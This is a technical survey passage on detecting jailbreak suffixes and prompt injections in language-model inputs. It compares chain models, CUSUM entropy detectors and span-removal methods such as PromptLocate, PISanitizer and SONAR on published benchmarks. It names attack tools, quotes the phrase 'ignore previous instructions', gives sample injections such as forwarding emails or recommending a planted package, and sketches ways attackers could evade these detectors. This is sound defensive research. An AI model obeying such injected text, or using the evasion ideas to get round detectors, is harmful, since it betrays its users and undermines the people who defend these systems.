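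The difference is large under the default settings, where the prior odds in favour of an attack in a 40-token prompt are about $e^{40}$, or $2\times10^{17}$, to one. If the suffix example has 40 tokens, its posterior of $9.8\times10^{-28}$ corresponds to a $1/B$ of about $2\times10^{-10}$. That would still be strong evidence, but not a guarantee, because real clean prompts don't follow GPT-2's probabilities.

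A defender can avoid relying on the language model by ranking a new prompt's score among those of $N$ clean prompts. If $k$ of the clean prompts look at least as suspicious as the new one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. This assumes that the new prompt, if clean, comes from the same kind of traffic as the other clean prompts. With 107 clean prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/108, or about 0.009.

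### What a calibration test would need

A posterior probability can be useful without being a p-value if it is calibrated. About 90% of the prompts that the detector gives a 90% probability of being clean should then be clean. Hu and colleagues report precision, recall, F1, AUROC and IoU, none of which measures calibration. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 1 if every clean request had received 0.51 and every attack 0.49.

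To test calibration, a defender would fix $\lambda$ and $\mu$, then score new prompts that include attacks and hard cases such as code and other languages. The defender would then group the prompts by their predicted probability of being clean and compare each group's average prediction with the share that is actually clean. If a detector is calibrated on a set that is half attacks, its odds of an attack must be divided by 999 for traffic in which one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

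Checking extreme probabilities requires very large samples. If a detector's 0.99997 probability of being clean is accurate, about three in 100,000 prompts given that probability contain an attack. Even if a defender checked 100,000 such prompts and found no attack, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be three in 100,000, the same rate that probability implies. No feasible experiment could verify a probability of $9.8\times10^{-28}$. The logarithmic score offers a partial check because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. The penalty is 10.4 nats for an attack given a 0.99997 probability of being clean, compared with 0.7 for one given a probability of 0.5.

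The tokens' marginal probabilities are easier to examine. With 34 tokens per prompt, 107 attacks contain about 3,600 tokens with known labels, and those near the start of a suffix should often have intermediate probabilities. Errors on tokens in the same prompt tend to occur together, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole prompts. If the probabilities are too extreme, which is likely when the scoring model repeats the same error over many tokens, the defender can divide all the log-odds by a constant fitted on separate data. This makes the probabilities less extreme and keeps their order.

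### The workshop version and later comparisons

Hu and colleagues presented the method again in 2025, at a workshop on trust in language models at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their poster describes the same two algorithms with the same small GPT-2, and its only reference is Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper on GCG. It mentions no new attack families, harder clean prompts or held-out split. The poster corrects a sign error in the formula for the prior. The first version adds $\lambda$ for each label change instead of subtracting it, which would reward changes, although the algorithms in the same paper penalise them.

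Later studies have tended to use other methods for comparison. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite the chain model, but their main tests compare their detector with global and windowed perplexity. *SALLIE* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal states, runs Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter with the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that Hu and colleagues used. *GuardNet* (2025) scores the labels of individual tokens, but compares its results with those of a method called Dynamic-Attention. None of these comparisons provides an independent score for the chain model.

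A rerun would take little computing time, since Hu and colleagues ran all their experiments in less than one hour on a single graphics card. Most of the work would be collecting varied attacks and realistic clean prompts.

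## Fluent suffixes and the search for a change point

Attack programs that optimise suffixes for fluency remove the high surprisal that Hu and colleagues' chain model relies on. Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead monitor the language model's uncertainty about each next token and look for a change point, a position where the statistical behaviour of this sequence shifts.

### Why readable suffixes escape the chain model

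GCG selects a token only because it makes the model more likely to comply. AutoDAN's search also rewards readability, AdvPrompter uses a smaller language model to write the suffix, and BEAST is designed to keep its suffixes fluent. All three favour tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, and which therefore have low surprisal.

The chain then fails as it does on an injected instruction in plain English, and no coupling strength helps. Changing the bias doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a fluent suffix of 20 tokens averages 4 nats of surprisal per token, and the request before it averages 3. With a bias of $\mu=-7.3$, the cut-off is 3.5 nats, halfway between the two, so on average the suffix provides 10 nats of evidence for the adversarial label and 20 ordinary tokens provide 10 nats against it. But surprisal varies a lot from token to token. If its standard deviation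 is 3 nats and the tokens are independent, the total for 20 tokens has a standard deviation of about 13 nats, and nearly a quarter of ordinary stretches would look adversarial. Over 80 tokens the share falls to about 7%, because the average evidence grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the noise grows only with its square root.

A detector for fluent suffixes therefore has to add up small deviations over many tokens. It also needs an accurate estimate of the normal level, since an error of half a nat per token would be as large as the deviations themselves.

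### A running total of uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues take the normal level from the system prompt, which stays the same across a deployment. They compute the next-token entropy at each of its positions and take the median $\hat\mu_0$. For the scale $\hat\sigma_0$, they multiply the median distance from $\hat\mu_0$ by 1.4826, which makes it match the standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution. A few extreme tokens hardly affect either value. Each user token then gets a standardised entropy:

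$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}$$

The detector adds these values with a CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a procedure from the 1950s:

$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+Z_t-k),\qquad W_0=0$$

The slack $k$ is a fixed deduction per token, which is zero in the main experiments. The total rises when entropy is above the normal level and falls when it is below, but it can't go below zero, so a long predictable passage can't offset the rise from a later attack. The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix began one token after the last position before the alarm where the total was zero. Alshaalan and Rodrigues rank prompts by the highest total each one reaches.

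In the following made-up example, the system prompt has a median entropy of 2 nats and a scale of 1 nat, the threshold is 4, and the suffix starts at token 7.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| $Z_t$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 | −1.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
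| $W_t$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

The suffix begins at token 7, and the alarm comes four tokens later, at token 11. The last reset is at token 4, so the estimated onset is token 5, two tokens early. The entropy at token 7 can't reflect the suffix yet.

The classical CUSUM adds log-likelihood ratios instead of standardised values. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that these ratios are negative on average before the change and positive after it, so the total stays near zero and then climbs. If $Z_t$ is normal with variance 1 and its mean rises from 0 to $\Delta$, the log-likelihood ratio is $\Delta(Z_t-\Delta/2)$, so the two versions coincide when the slack $k$ is half the expected shift. A slack of $k=0.5$ therefore suits a suffix that raises entropy by one standard deviation.

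With $k=0$ the total has no downward drift on ordinary text, so its peak tends to be higher for longer prompts. For independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected peak is roughly $1.25\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ tokens, or about 12 after 100 tokens and 25 after 400. A threshold that suits short questions may therefore be too low for long documents.

### The chain model as a CUSUM with a ceiling

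Hu and colleagues' chain model contains a CUSUM too. Let $D_t$ be the cost of the best labelling of the first $t$ tokens that ends in "ordinary", minus the cost of the best one that ends in "adversarial". The Viterbi recursion updates the two costs as follows:

$$\delta_t(0)=\min\left[\delta_{t-1}(0),\;\delta_{t-1}(1)+\lambda\right]$$

$$\delta_t(1)=\min\left[\delta_{t-1}(1),\;\delta_{t-1}(0)+\lambda\right]+\mu-\ell_t$$

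Subtracting the second line from the first, after taking $\delta_{t-1}(1)$ out of both minima, gives

$$D_t=\min(D_{t-1},\lambda)-\min(0,\,D_{t-1}+\lambda)+\ell_t-\mu$$

If $D_{t-1}$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the first two terms add up to $D_{t-1}$. Above that range they equal $\lambda$, and below it $-\lambda$. Each step therefore clips the old difference to the range from $-\lambda$ to $\lambda$ and adds the new token's net evidence:

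$$D_t=\mathrm{clip}(D_{t-1},-\lambda,\lambda)+\ell_t-\mu$$

The limits arise because a labelling can always switch for a penalty of $\lambda$, so earlier tokens can never favour one label for the next token by more than that. Adding $\lambda$ to the difference, $V_t=D_t+\lambda$, moves the floor to zero:

$$V_t=\min\left[\max(V_{t-1},0),\,2\lambda\right]+\ell_t-\mu$$

Without the ceiling at $2\lambda$, and with $\mu=0$, this is a version of CUSUM that Xie and colleagues write as $W_n=(W_{n-1})^++\ell(X_n)$, where the superscript plus means that negative values become zero. For independent observations with known distributions, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any procedure with the same false-alarm rate. A CUSUM starts at zero, while the chain starts at $V_0=\lambda$ because a prompt may begin with adversarial tokens without a penalty. Adding an imaginary ordinary token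 before the prompt would remove this difference.

The two methods also find the onset in the same way, as their rules show:

| | CUSUM | Chain model |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | total reaches the threshold | $V_n>\lambda$ at the last token |
| First adversarial token | one after the last reset | one after the last negative $V_t$ |
| Last adversarial token | no estimate | last $V_t$ above $2\lambda$, if ordinary text follows |

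The next table shows the recursion applied to the six-token prompt from the earlier exact inference example, with $\lambda=4$, $\mu=0$ and a seventh, ordinary token added.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 4 | 12 | 5 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| $\ell_t-\mu$ | −6.8 | 1.2 | −5.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | −7.8 |
| $V_t$ | −2.8 | 1.2 | −4.6 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.6 | −1.2 |

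After six tokens, $V_6=6.6$ exceeds 4, and the last negative value is at token 3, so the chain marks tokens 4 to 6. The seventh token lowers the total to −1.2, and because the total never exceeded $2\lambda=8$, the chain now labels all seven tokens ordinary. A CUSUM with a threshold of 4 would have raised an alarm at token 5 and could not withdraw it.

The ceiling matters most when an attack is in the middle of a document. Suppose 40 adversarial tokens each add 3 nats of net evidence, and each ordinary token afterwards subtracts 6.8 nats. A CUSUM would reach 120 nats and need 18 ordinary tokens to return to zero. With the default $\lambda=20$, the chain's total never rises above 43 nats and falls below zero after six ordinary tokens, so the chain can detect a second attack soon after the first.

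The link also lets us read $\lambda$ as an alarm threshold. Xie and colleagues show that a CUSUM with a threshold of $|\log\alpha|$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ per observation, if the ordinary distribution is correct. Under some technical conditions, they extend the result to dependent data, using conditional probabilities like those of a language model. A threshold of 20 nats corresponds to at most one false alarm in 485 million tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover the chain's default settings, because real text doesn't follow GPT-2's probabilities and $\mu=-1$ adds a nat to every token's evidence. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the evidence per token, which agrees with the seven tokens calculated earlier for a suffix at 3 nats per token.

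Hu and colleagues' probabilistic version has a classical counterpart as well. Let $R_t$ be the odds, given the first $t$ tokens, that token $t$ is adversarial. If labels could never return to ordinary and $\mu=0$, the quantity $T_t=e^{\lambda}R_t$ would follow

$$T_t=(1+T_{t-1})\,e^{\ell_t}$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas a CUSUM uses only the most likely one.

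The entropy detector thus differs from the chain more in the evidence it uses than in how it combines that evidence. The chain compares each token with a fixed description of gibberish, whereas the entropy detector compares it with what is normal for the deployed model. This lets the entropy detector detect changes far too small to suggest randomly chosen tokens.

### Results on perplexity-matched prompts

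Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a separate perplexity-matched test set for each of six open chat models, with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts in each set. The suffixes came from AdvPrompter (312), GCG (200), AutoDAN (200), BEAST (100) and AutoDAN-HGA (200), a separate program that recombines promising prompts. Half of the benign prompts came from a multilingual set of questions and half from a set of instructions, with perplexities matched to those of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST attacks. Global perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 across the six models.

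The next table compares the CUSUM with the best of five windowed perplexity filters, chosen separately for each model. Both AUROC columns use the settings from the main test, which for the CUSUM means $k=0$.

| Model | Window F1 | CUSUM F1, k = −0.5 | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | Window AUROC | CUSUM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
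| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

At $k=0$ the CUSUM clearly outperforms the window on both LLaMA models and on the larger Qwen model. On Vicuna-7B the F1 scores are practically tied and the window has the higher AUROC. The CUSUM's leads of 0.03 on Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B are small compared with its standard deviations across test folds, which are 0.11 and 0.08 respectively.

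A negative slack improves the F1 score on every model, although the classical theory does not include it. With $k=-0.5$, the total rises by half a unit per token even when entropy is normal, so it partly measures prompt length. Suffixes make prompts longer, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the benign prompts by perplexity, not length. Length may therefore explain some of the improvement, as well as part of the result at $k=0$, where peaks also grow with length. A second benign set matched by length would show whether it does.

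Alshaalan and Rodrigues also replaced the benign prompts with ones whose perplexities followed the attack distribution multiplied by 2 or 3. With retuned thresholds, the CUSUM's average F1 over the six models rose from 0.81 to 0.82 with both multipliers, while the best window's fell from 0.77 to 0.75 with a multiplier of 2 and 0.74 with a multiplier of 3.

### Attack families left out of the tuning

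An attacker may use a program that the defender has never seen. To simulate this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack family out when choosing the threshold, then tested the detector on that family and the benign prompts. They repeated this for every family and model, using pools of three, four and five families. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Families in the pool | CUSUM, k = 0 | CUSUM, k = −0.5 | Best window |
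|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

At the standard setting, the CUSUM loses its advantage over the windows. The comparison slightly favours the windows, because each test uses the window length that did best on it, but the results give no evidence that the CUSUM's threshold transfers better to new attacks.

The low scores look worse than they are because each test has far fewer attacks than benign prompts. If a detector catches 85% of 200 attacks and flags 22% of 1,012 benign prompts, it raises 170 correct alarms and 223 false ones, for an F1 of 0.57. Most of the drop from around 0.8 comes from this imbalance, and a smaller part comes from the threshold's poorer fit.

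The AUROC is 0.87 to 0.90 for the CUSUM at $k=-0.5$ and 0.87 to 0.89 for the windows. These values don't test generalisation, since they don't depend on the threshold, the only part of the CUSUM that Alshaalan and Rodrigues fit to attacks.

### Surprisal works better than entropy

On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran the CUSUM on surprisal. The table sets both CUSUM versions beside the single-token scores given earlier.

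| | Surprisal F1 | Surprisal AUROC | Entropy F1 | Entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.706 |

Accumulating the signal with CUSUM raises the F1 score by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Under CUSUM, surprisal scores 0.06 higher than entropy, so it gives the best detector in the paper, although the main results use entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep entropy because the system prompt provides a baseline for it but, they say, not for surprisal. They report this comparison for only one model, so it is unclear whether surprisal also does better on Vicuna, where the entropy version was weakest.

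This is the closest thing to a test of the chain model's principle on fluent attacks. It suggests that surprisal is still informative when a suffix reads naturally, if the detector sums it relative to a suitable baseline. Hu and colleagues' version would then fail on such text because it models attacks with a uniform distribution, not because it links neighbouring tokens.

### Where the alarms fall

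Alshaalan and Rodrigues report that 79.6% of the CUSUM's alarms on LLaMA-2-7B were inside the adversarial suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. The other 20.4% of the CUSUM's alarms were on benign prompts, and no attack prompt triggered an alarm before its suffix. The 79.6% is therefore the detector's precision, meaning the share of flagged prompts that contained an attack.

Together with the F1 score, precision gives the false-positive rate, which the main results don't state. Writing $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall,

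$$R=\frac{F_1\,P}{2P-F_1}=\frac{0.82\times0.796}{2\times0.796-0.82}\approx0.85$$

The detector caught about 856 of the 1,012 attacks. If these made up 79.6% of the prompts it flagged, it also flagged about 220 benign prompts, or roughly 22% of all benign prompts. The same calculation gives about 42% for the best windowed filter.

The paper's appendix supports this estimate. On a separate set of 724 attacks and just under 800 benign prompts, the CUSUM flagged 29% of benign prompts when their perplexities matched those of the attacks. When the benign perplexities were two and three times as high, it flagged 20% and 18%. It caught 83% or 84% of the attacks in each case.

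A false-positive rate of 22% is far too high for blocking prompts automatically. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would raise about 260 false alarms for every attack it caught. The rate wouldn't necessarily be lower on everyday traffic, because in the appendix it was highest for the benign prompts with the lowest perplexity. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this to the steady entropy of difficult but benign text. Another possible reason is that prompts with very high perplexity are often short, which leaves the total little time to grow. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend using the detector as a first stage, for example to choose which prompts to send to Llama Guard.

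The absence of early alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. The threshold gave no alarms on the requests before the suffixes, but it gave alarms on about a fifth of the benign prompts. The requests must have been easier text, probably because they are short and in English. A long multilingual document placed before an attack could well trigger an alarm before the attack's first token.

An alarm inside the suffix doesn't show that the estimated onset is right either. A CUSUM normally raises its alarm some tokens after the change, while the onset estimate goes back to the last reset, which may be in the user's own text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report how far their onset estimates are from the true onsets, and they give no token-level precision or recall. So their results can't be compared with Hu and colleagues' scores for locating suffixes.

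### Entropy inside the model

Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the model's predictions from its last layer (the last of the processing steps that each token passes through). In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (June 2026), Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues compute entropy at eight layers by applying the model's output step to its intermediate states. This technique, called the logit lens, roughly estimates what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer.

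For each prompt, they then measure how entropy trends from token to token. Monotonicity, their best measure on two of the three models, is the share of steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up on Gemma-7b. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, monotonicity separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma.

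The harmful prompts in this test were plain requests from three standard collections, without optimised suffixes. They contain no adversarial tokens under the definition used for token labelling. The method gives each prompt a single score and does not locate tokens within it. Nikolenko and colleagues also did not check whether the prompts made a model comply.

Their explanation, that the signal lies in the trend in entropy, not its overall level, is only partly convincing. Their appendix shows that mean entropy at the last layer they examined reached an average AUROC of 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen, not far below the score for monotonicity. These figures also fit poorly with Alshaalan and Rodrigues' observation that harmful and harmless requests have entropies similar to the system prompt's. The two papers use different models and different benign prompts, so both may be right about their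 own data.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. When Nikolenko and colleagues used harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean these harmless prompts usually looked more suspicious than the harmful ones. The measure seems to respond to how a prompt is written and what it is about. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with simple baselines, such as length and topic, to future work.

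An intermediate layer could still provide a better signal for a CUSUM or a chain. Testing that would require a baseline for each layer and prompts with known suffix positions.

### Dependent tokens and adaptive attackers

Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not claim that their detector is optimal. The classical optimality results for CUSUM assume independent observations and use log-likelihood ratios, but this detector uses entropy, and successive tokens depend strongly on each other. Positive dependence makes long runs of high entropy more common in ordinary text. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.3 that fades geometrically with distance, their sum fluctuates about 36% more than a sum of independent values, and a threshold calculated for independent tokens would cause too many false alarms. Choosing the threshold on real prompts avoids that error, but only for traffic that resembles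 those prompts.

They also warn that attackers may design suffixes to minimise the change in entropy. Some of the GCG suffixes in their test were optimised to evade Llama Guard as well, but none of the attacks was optimised against the CUSUM. Keeping entropy low would leave the attacker fewer plausible tokens to choose from, which might make an attack less effective. Nobody has measured this effect, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on their measure either.

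The experiments cover only suffixes appended to a user's prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks at the start of a prompt and instructions hidden in retrieved documents to future work. Detecting instructions in documents would require at least a new baseline, because a harmless web page can differ from the system prompt from its first word, and the total would rise before any injected instruction appeared.

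## Injected instructions written in ordinary language

Even a fluent suffix slightly disturbs a language model's predictions, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues' detector adds up those disturbances. An injected instruction may not disturb the predictions at all. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise an email containing the sentence "Please forward this email to the address below". Honest emails often contain such sentences, so its tokens may all be predictable. The sentence's surprisal is also the same whether a colleague or an attacker wrote it.

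### Instructions inside data

The sentence is adversarial because of its role. The user supplied the email as data to be read, and the attacker put an instruction in it for the assistant to carry out. The correct label therefore depends on facts outside the sentence, such as who wrote it, whom it addresses and what the user wanted. Three borderline cases test this definition:

| Text inside the data | Added by an attacker to change the model's behaviour? | An instruction? | Correct label |
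|---|---|---|---|
| Attack quoted in a security article | no | only in form | ordinary |
| "Hold the reset button for ten seconds" in a manual | no | yes, to the reader | ordinary |
| False claim planted on a web page | yes | no | adversarial |

When a security article quotes an instruction as its main example, the instruction isn't addressed to the model, so its tokens are ordinary rather than adversarial. A model might still obey it. A cautious defender might delete it, but a summary of the article would then lack the main example. Quotation marks don't reliably show that an instruction is harmless, because an attacker can put them around a real attack.

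An instruction in a manual is addressed to the person reading it. Legitimate and injected instructions are harder to tell apart when the user has asked an AI agent to act on a document. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested its defence on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools such as email and banking. Without any attack, the defence lowered the agent's task score from 0.82 to 0.71. In 11 of the 13 cases where it did harm, the text contained a legitimate instruction that the task required, such as a request to pay a bill by transfer to a given account. A fraudulent bill could use the same words with a different account number, so a detector can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

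A detector that looks for instructions will miss adversarial text that contains none, such as a false claim. Geng and colleagues give the example of a planted sentence that calls a package named MalHttp the best one for parsing HTML. A model that answers questions from the page may then recommend MalHttp. *PromptLocate* describes the same limit for reviews, where an attacker who wants a negative rating can add a negative sentence.

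Many injections also combine an instruction with the data it applies to, such as an order to classify a sentence followed by the sentence. The attacker added both parts, so the data is adversarial too, even though it isn't an instruction.

### Evidence of an instruction

Four recent methods locate such text without training a token tagger. PromptLocate (October 2025) and Geng and colleagues' PISanitizer (November 2025) find injected text so that a system can remove it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a method called SONAR. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) uses a method called Locate-and-Judge to look for malicious commands in skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to extend an AI agent.

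| Method | Unit labelled | Evidence | How neighbours are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLocate | part of a sentence | a detector's verdict, and the effect on the probability of later text | tests units together, then marks data after an instruction |
| PISanitizer | token | attention from the first output token | smooths scores and merges nearby peaks |
| SONAR | sentence | conflict with the user's instruction, or command-like wording | grows a block outwards from suspicious sentences |
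| Locate-and-Judge | paragraph, bullet, code block or similar | attention, then a language model's verdict | does not join them |

*PromptLocate* uses a modified version of DataSentinel, a language model fine-tuned to classify whole texts by their effect on its output. A prompt tells the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the text probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead. DataSentinel works less well on fragments, so *PromptLocate* adds 500 clean and 500 contaminated fragments to its training data.

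PISanitizer tells a model to obey whatever the text says. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, generates a single token, and the method records how much attention that token pays to each token of the text. Let $a_k^{lh}$ be the attention to token $k$ from head $h$ in layer $l$, where a layer is one processing step and its $H$ heads work in parallel. The token's score is its average attention in the layer where that average is highest:

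$$s_k=\max_l \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh}$$

The instruction to obey everything matters because attention also falls on harmless text that helps answer a question. When Geng and colleagues replaced that instruction with the user's question, the score on clean texts from HotpotQA, a question-answering test, fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

SONAR uses a natural language inference model, a small classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Let $c_i$ be the probability that sentence $i$ contradicts the user's instruction. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the instruction entails the sentence, minus the probability that it contradicts it. SONAR computes

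$$q_i=z(c_i)+z(-a_i)$$

where $z$ converts a value into standard deviations above the average for that text. Sentences whose $q_i$ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean become "seeds", from which the method builds a larger block.

This threshold cannot work on very short texts. Among $N$ numbers, none can be more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, which for three sentences is 1.41. The clean texts in Datta and colleagues' main test average 2.2 sentences, and those with the simplest injection average 3.2. For many of these texts, the seed must come from either the rule that picks any sentence the classifier rates as probably an instruction or command, or the rule that picks the most suspicious sentence if no other seed exists. This could also explain why varying the detection thresholds did not change the results. Datta and colleagues attribute that to a clear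 separation between injected and honest sentences.

The second rule is necessary because many injections don't contradict the user. For example, a request to answer in German is compatible with a translation task. But the rule tests only whether a sentence is a command, so it may also select the manual's instruction.

### From fragments to a whole span

PromptLocate first splits each sentence into segments wherever two consecutive words have dissimilar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. It then finds the shortest opening stretch of the text that the detector flags, and marks the last segment of that stretch. It removes this segment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags what remains. It can therefore find an instruction cut into several pieces even if no piece looks suspicious by itself.

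The injected data needs another kind of evidence, because the detector responds to instructions. PromptLocate takes a candidate stretch $D$ directly after a marked instruction and measures how much it lowers the probability of the text $R$ that follows:

$$\mathrm{CIS}=\log P(R\mid I,B)-\log P(R\mid I,B,D)$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, $B$ is the earlier text that the method has not marked, and CIS stands for "contextual inconsistency score". Suppose $R$ is a set of honest product reviews, to which GPT-2 gives a log-probability of −200 nats after the earlier reviews and −206 nats if $D$ comes in between. The score is 6 nats, which suggests that $D$ doesn't belong with the reviews. PromptLocate marks the shortest candidate with a positive score, provided that the detector finds no injection in the text once that candidate is removed. This score measures how much the suspicious tokens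 disturb the prediction of the text that follows, whereas Hu and colleagues' chain model measures how surprising the tokens themselves are.

If no candidate qualifies, the algorithm marks everything up to the next instruction or the end of the text. This suits the benchmark's standard attacks, which append the injected prompt to the data. When the injected prompt is elsewhere, the algorithm can remove legitimate text. Even when the score works perfectly, the algorithm marks at least one segment after each instruction if any text follows. So if an injected instruction, such as an order to forward an email, has no data of its own, the algorithm also marks part of the legitimate email that follows.

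PISanitizer groups tokens more simply than the chain model does. It smooths the attention scores over five or nine tokens, finds the peaks, and merges peaks fewer than ten tokens apart. It removes the group with the highest score if that score exceeds 0.01, and repeats the procedure up to five times. The decision depends on the group's highest-scoring token, so evidence doesn't add up along a span as it does in the chain model. PISanitizer also lacks the chain model's penalty for label changes, which makes spans in mid-document harder for the chain model to detect.

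SONAR extends the block from its seeds to adjacent sentences that fit poorly with the user's instruction. It also removes sentences closely tied to a seed by entailment, such as "Here is my response:". The published algorithm removes everything between the first and last seed, however ordinary it is. An attacker who only wants to make a document useless could plant one command near each end and make SONAR delete most of the text between them.

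All three methods work better with joining than without it:

- PromptLocate with the unmodified DataSentinel raised its location score from 0.55 to 0.92 by testing segments in groups. With the modified detector, the score rose only from 0.96 to 0.97, so grouping mainly compensates for a detector that handles fragments badly.
- PISanitizer kept its full score of 0.59 on clean HotpotQA texts and let 1% of attacks succeed. Thresholds on individual tokens either lowered the clean score to 0.54 or let 11% to 16% of attacks succeed.
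- SONAR let 1.4% of "ignore previous instructions" attacks succeed, compared with 25.5% when it removed only the seeds. Dropping either of its two ways of extending the block made no difference to attack success, so each can apparently stand in for the other.

The clearest test of joining uses ten product reviews, with one attack split across three consecutive reviews and the other seven honest. When the modified detector checked one review at a time, it missed 32% of the contaminated reviews and flagged 44% of the honest ones. *PromptLocate* reports corresponding rates of 2% and 1% with the group search and the data step.

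### Location accuracy and attack success

PromptLocate's main test combined seven user tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, with seven attacker tasks from the OpenPromptInjection benchmark. Each of seven attack methods produced 4,900 contaminated texts. PromptLocate located the injections with an F1 score of 0.94 to 0.98, based on the longest sequence of words that the marked text and the true injection share in the same order. Methods that trace a model's reply back to parts of its input scored between 0.21 and 0.78 on the same segments. On the four AgentDojo environments, PromptLocate scored 0.81 to 0.96. It was weakest on workplace chat, where it recovered 73% of the injected words.

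PISanitizer's test is closer to the problem of finding a short instruction in a long document. Geng and colleagues inserted attacks at random positions in texts from LongBench, whose prompts run from 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Token precision averaged 0.80 and recall 0.90, so about one in five of the removed tokens was not part of an attack. Hu and colleagues' chain scored 0.90 and 0.98, but on short requests with gibberish suffixes, so these scores are a poor basis for comparing the methods. Datta and colleagues measure attack success and task performance, but not how accurately the injected text is located.

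The next table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after removal. The first row gives the model's average score on the attacker's task instead of a success rate.

| Method and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PromptLocate, seven attacks on short texts | 0.28–0.50 | 0.06–0.08 |
| PromptLocate, AgentDojo banking | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| PromptLocate, AgentDojo workplace chat | 0.92 | 0.05 |
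| PISanitizer, six long-text tasks, GCG-optimised injections | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 |
| SONAR, BIPIA emails | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| SONAR, BIPIA code | 0.83 | 0.15 |

BIPIA is a benchmark of indirect injections. The remaining attack success in the first row is partly an artefact, because a wrong answer to the user's task can happen to be the one the attacker wanted. When the user's and the attacker's tasks are both sentiment analysis, the score is still 0.06 after exactly the injected text is removed, compared with 0.09 for PromptLocate.

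PISanitizer's main tests count an attack as successful only if the model's output begins with the attacker's answer. Datta and colleagues show that such a rule can miss attacks that take effect later in a reply. Missed attacks probably don't explain PISanitizer's low attack success rates, since the rates were at most 1% in tests where a language model judged the whole output.

Results also depend on the benchmark. On BIPIA emails, Datta and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time with PromptLocate and 32.5% with no defence. They attribute this to its detector being trained heavily on OpenPromptInjection data, but *PromptLocate* describes the training texts as different in distribution from that benchmark. The attack format is a more likely cause, since the extra training fragments all came from a single attack method, which OpenPromptInjection also uses.

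### Recovering the clean text

If removal works, the model should perform the user's task about as well as it would have without an attack. PromptLocate comes close on many tasks:

| User task | No attack | Under attack | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
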